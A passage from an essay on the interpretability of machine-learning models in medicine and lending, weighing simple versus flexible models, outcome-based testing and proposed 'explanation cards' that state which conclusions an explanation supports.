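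Defenders reply that if the network calculates its prediction from the comparison with typical edges, the comparison can't come from some other calculation, whereas Adebayo and colleagues' test showed that an added map can. But doctors may still misread a faithful map, because it shows only which part of the image the network used, and they have to work out what in that part affected the prediction.

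The strong version is more realistic for tables than for images. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) reports that on nearly 100 data sets, a more explainable model was no less accurate in 70% of cases. This supports Rudin's advice to try a simple model first, but suggests that simplicity reduced accuracy in the other 30%.

Grote wants medical models to work outside the hospital where developers trained them, and simplicity can help. Lin and colleagues compare a linear model with a flexible one that has also learned a curved pattern from the first hospital. They assume that the linear part of the relationship and the distribution of the features are the same in both hospitals. If the curved pattern is 40% as strong in the second hospital, the linear model misses that 40%, while the flexible model overshoots by the other 60%. Their extra squared errors are proportional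 to 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so the linear model predicts better, as it does whenever less than half of the pattern carries over.

This is an argument about accuracy, and it doesn't make the weights any easier to interpret. The argument also fails if the linear part changes between hospitals, for example because only one of them sends asthma patients to intensive care.

### Is interpretability the right goal?

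The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability for the sake of other things, such as fair or justified decisions, and that there may be better ways to get those. Grote counts her among the pragmatists, who consider opacity a problem only when it prevents people from achieving some purpose.

Amsterdam's welfare model supports her view, because the city discovered the bias by counting mistakes in each group, not by reading the model.

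Grote also discusses Alex John London's proposal to judge medical models as we judge drugs, preferably in randomised trials, whether or not anyone can interpret them. Grote replies that a drug's effect often carries over from a trial to ordinary care, while a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor.

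The asthma rule is a good argument against both Krishnan and London. A trial would have exposed the danger, but only after hospitals had sent asthma patients home and some had died. The doctors recognised the danger by reading one rule. Testing outcomes also cannot replace the filtering that *Falling Trees* proposes, because doctors have to read a tree before they can object to it.

Both answers justify interpretability by a purpose it serves, as Krishnan asks, but neither shows that it is valuable in itself. A hospital that publishes a points table therefore has to tell readers what to use it for.

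### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that organisations provide an *explanation card* with each explanation, stating which conclusions it supports. The organisation, rather than readers, then has to work out what those conclusions are.

One of their examples is a loan applicant with $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She will probably assume that an even higher balance would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money but is also older. She may also think people like her would get the same advice. With a complicated model, all of these assumptions can be false even if the suggestion was correct on the day she received it.

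Günther and colleagues' sample card advises a different applicant, from an old German data set, to open a savings account and put in 100 marks. It says that any larger amount would also work and that her housing makes no difference. But the advice is guaranteed to work only if she doesn't open a current account, and a change of job could also alter the decision.

The model behind this card is a decision tree. The applicant could have found the condition about the current account herself if she had been given the tree and had known how to search it, but the suggestion alone would not have warned her. So at least some transparent models need a card, especially when people receive a single path or suggestion instead of the whole model.

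Readers of the apnoea table need this kind of card much less, because anyone can add up the points and see that losing weight never raises the score. They are more likely to draw wrong conclusions about patients than about the model, for instance that treating hypertension would cure apnoea. The sample cards don't address such mistakes. Günther and colleagues say that the doctor in their SHAP example wants to decide whether to trust the model, not to learn about heart disease.

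A card for a points table would therefore have to include different information, such as how much the points might change with another sample of patients and whether any of them have a causal meaning. Such a card is harder to write, because software can check every path through a tree but usually can't identify causes from patient records alone.

Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which will require providers of high-risk systems to give users the information they need to interpret the output. They haven't yet tested whether people understand the cards. Encouragingly, simpler warnings helped people in Tešić and Hahn's second experiment and in the one with overpriced New York flats.
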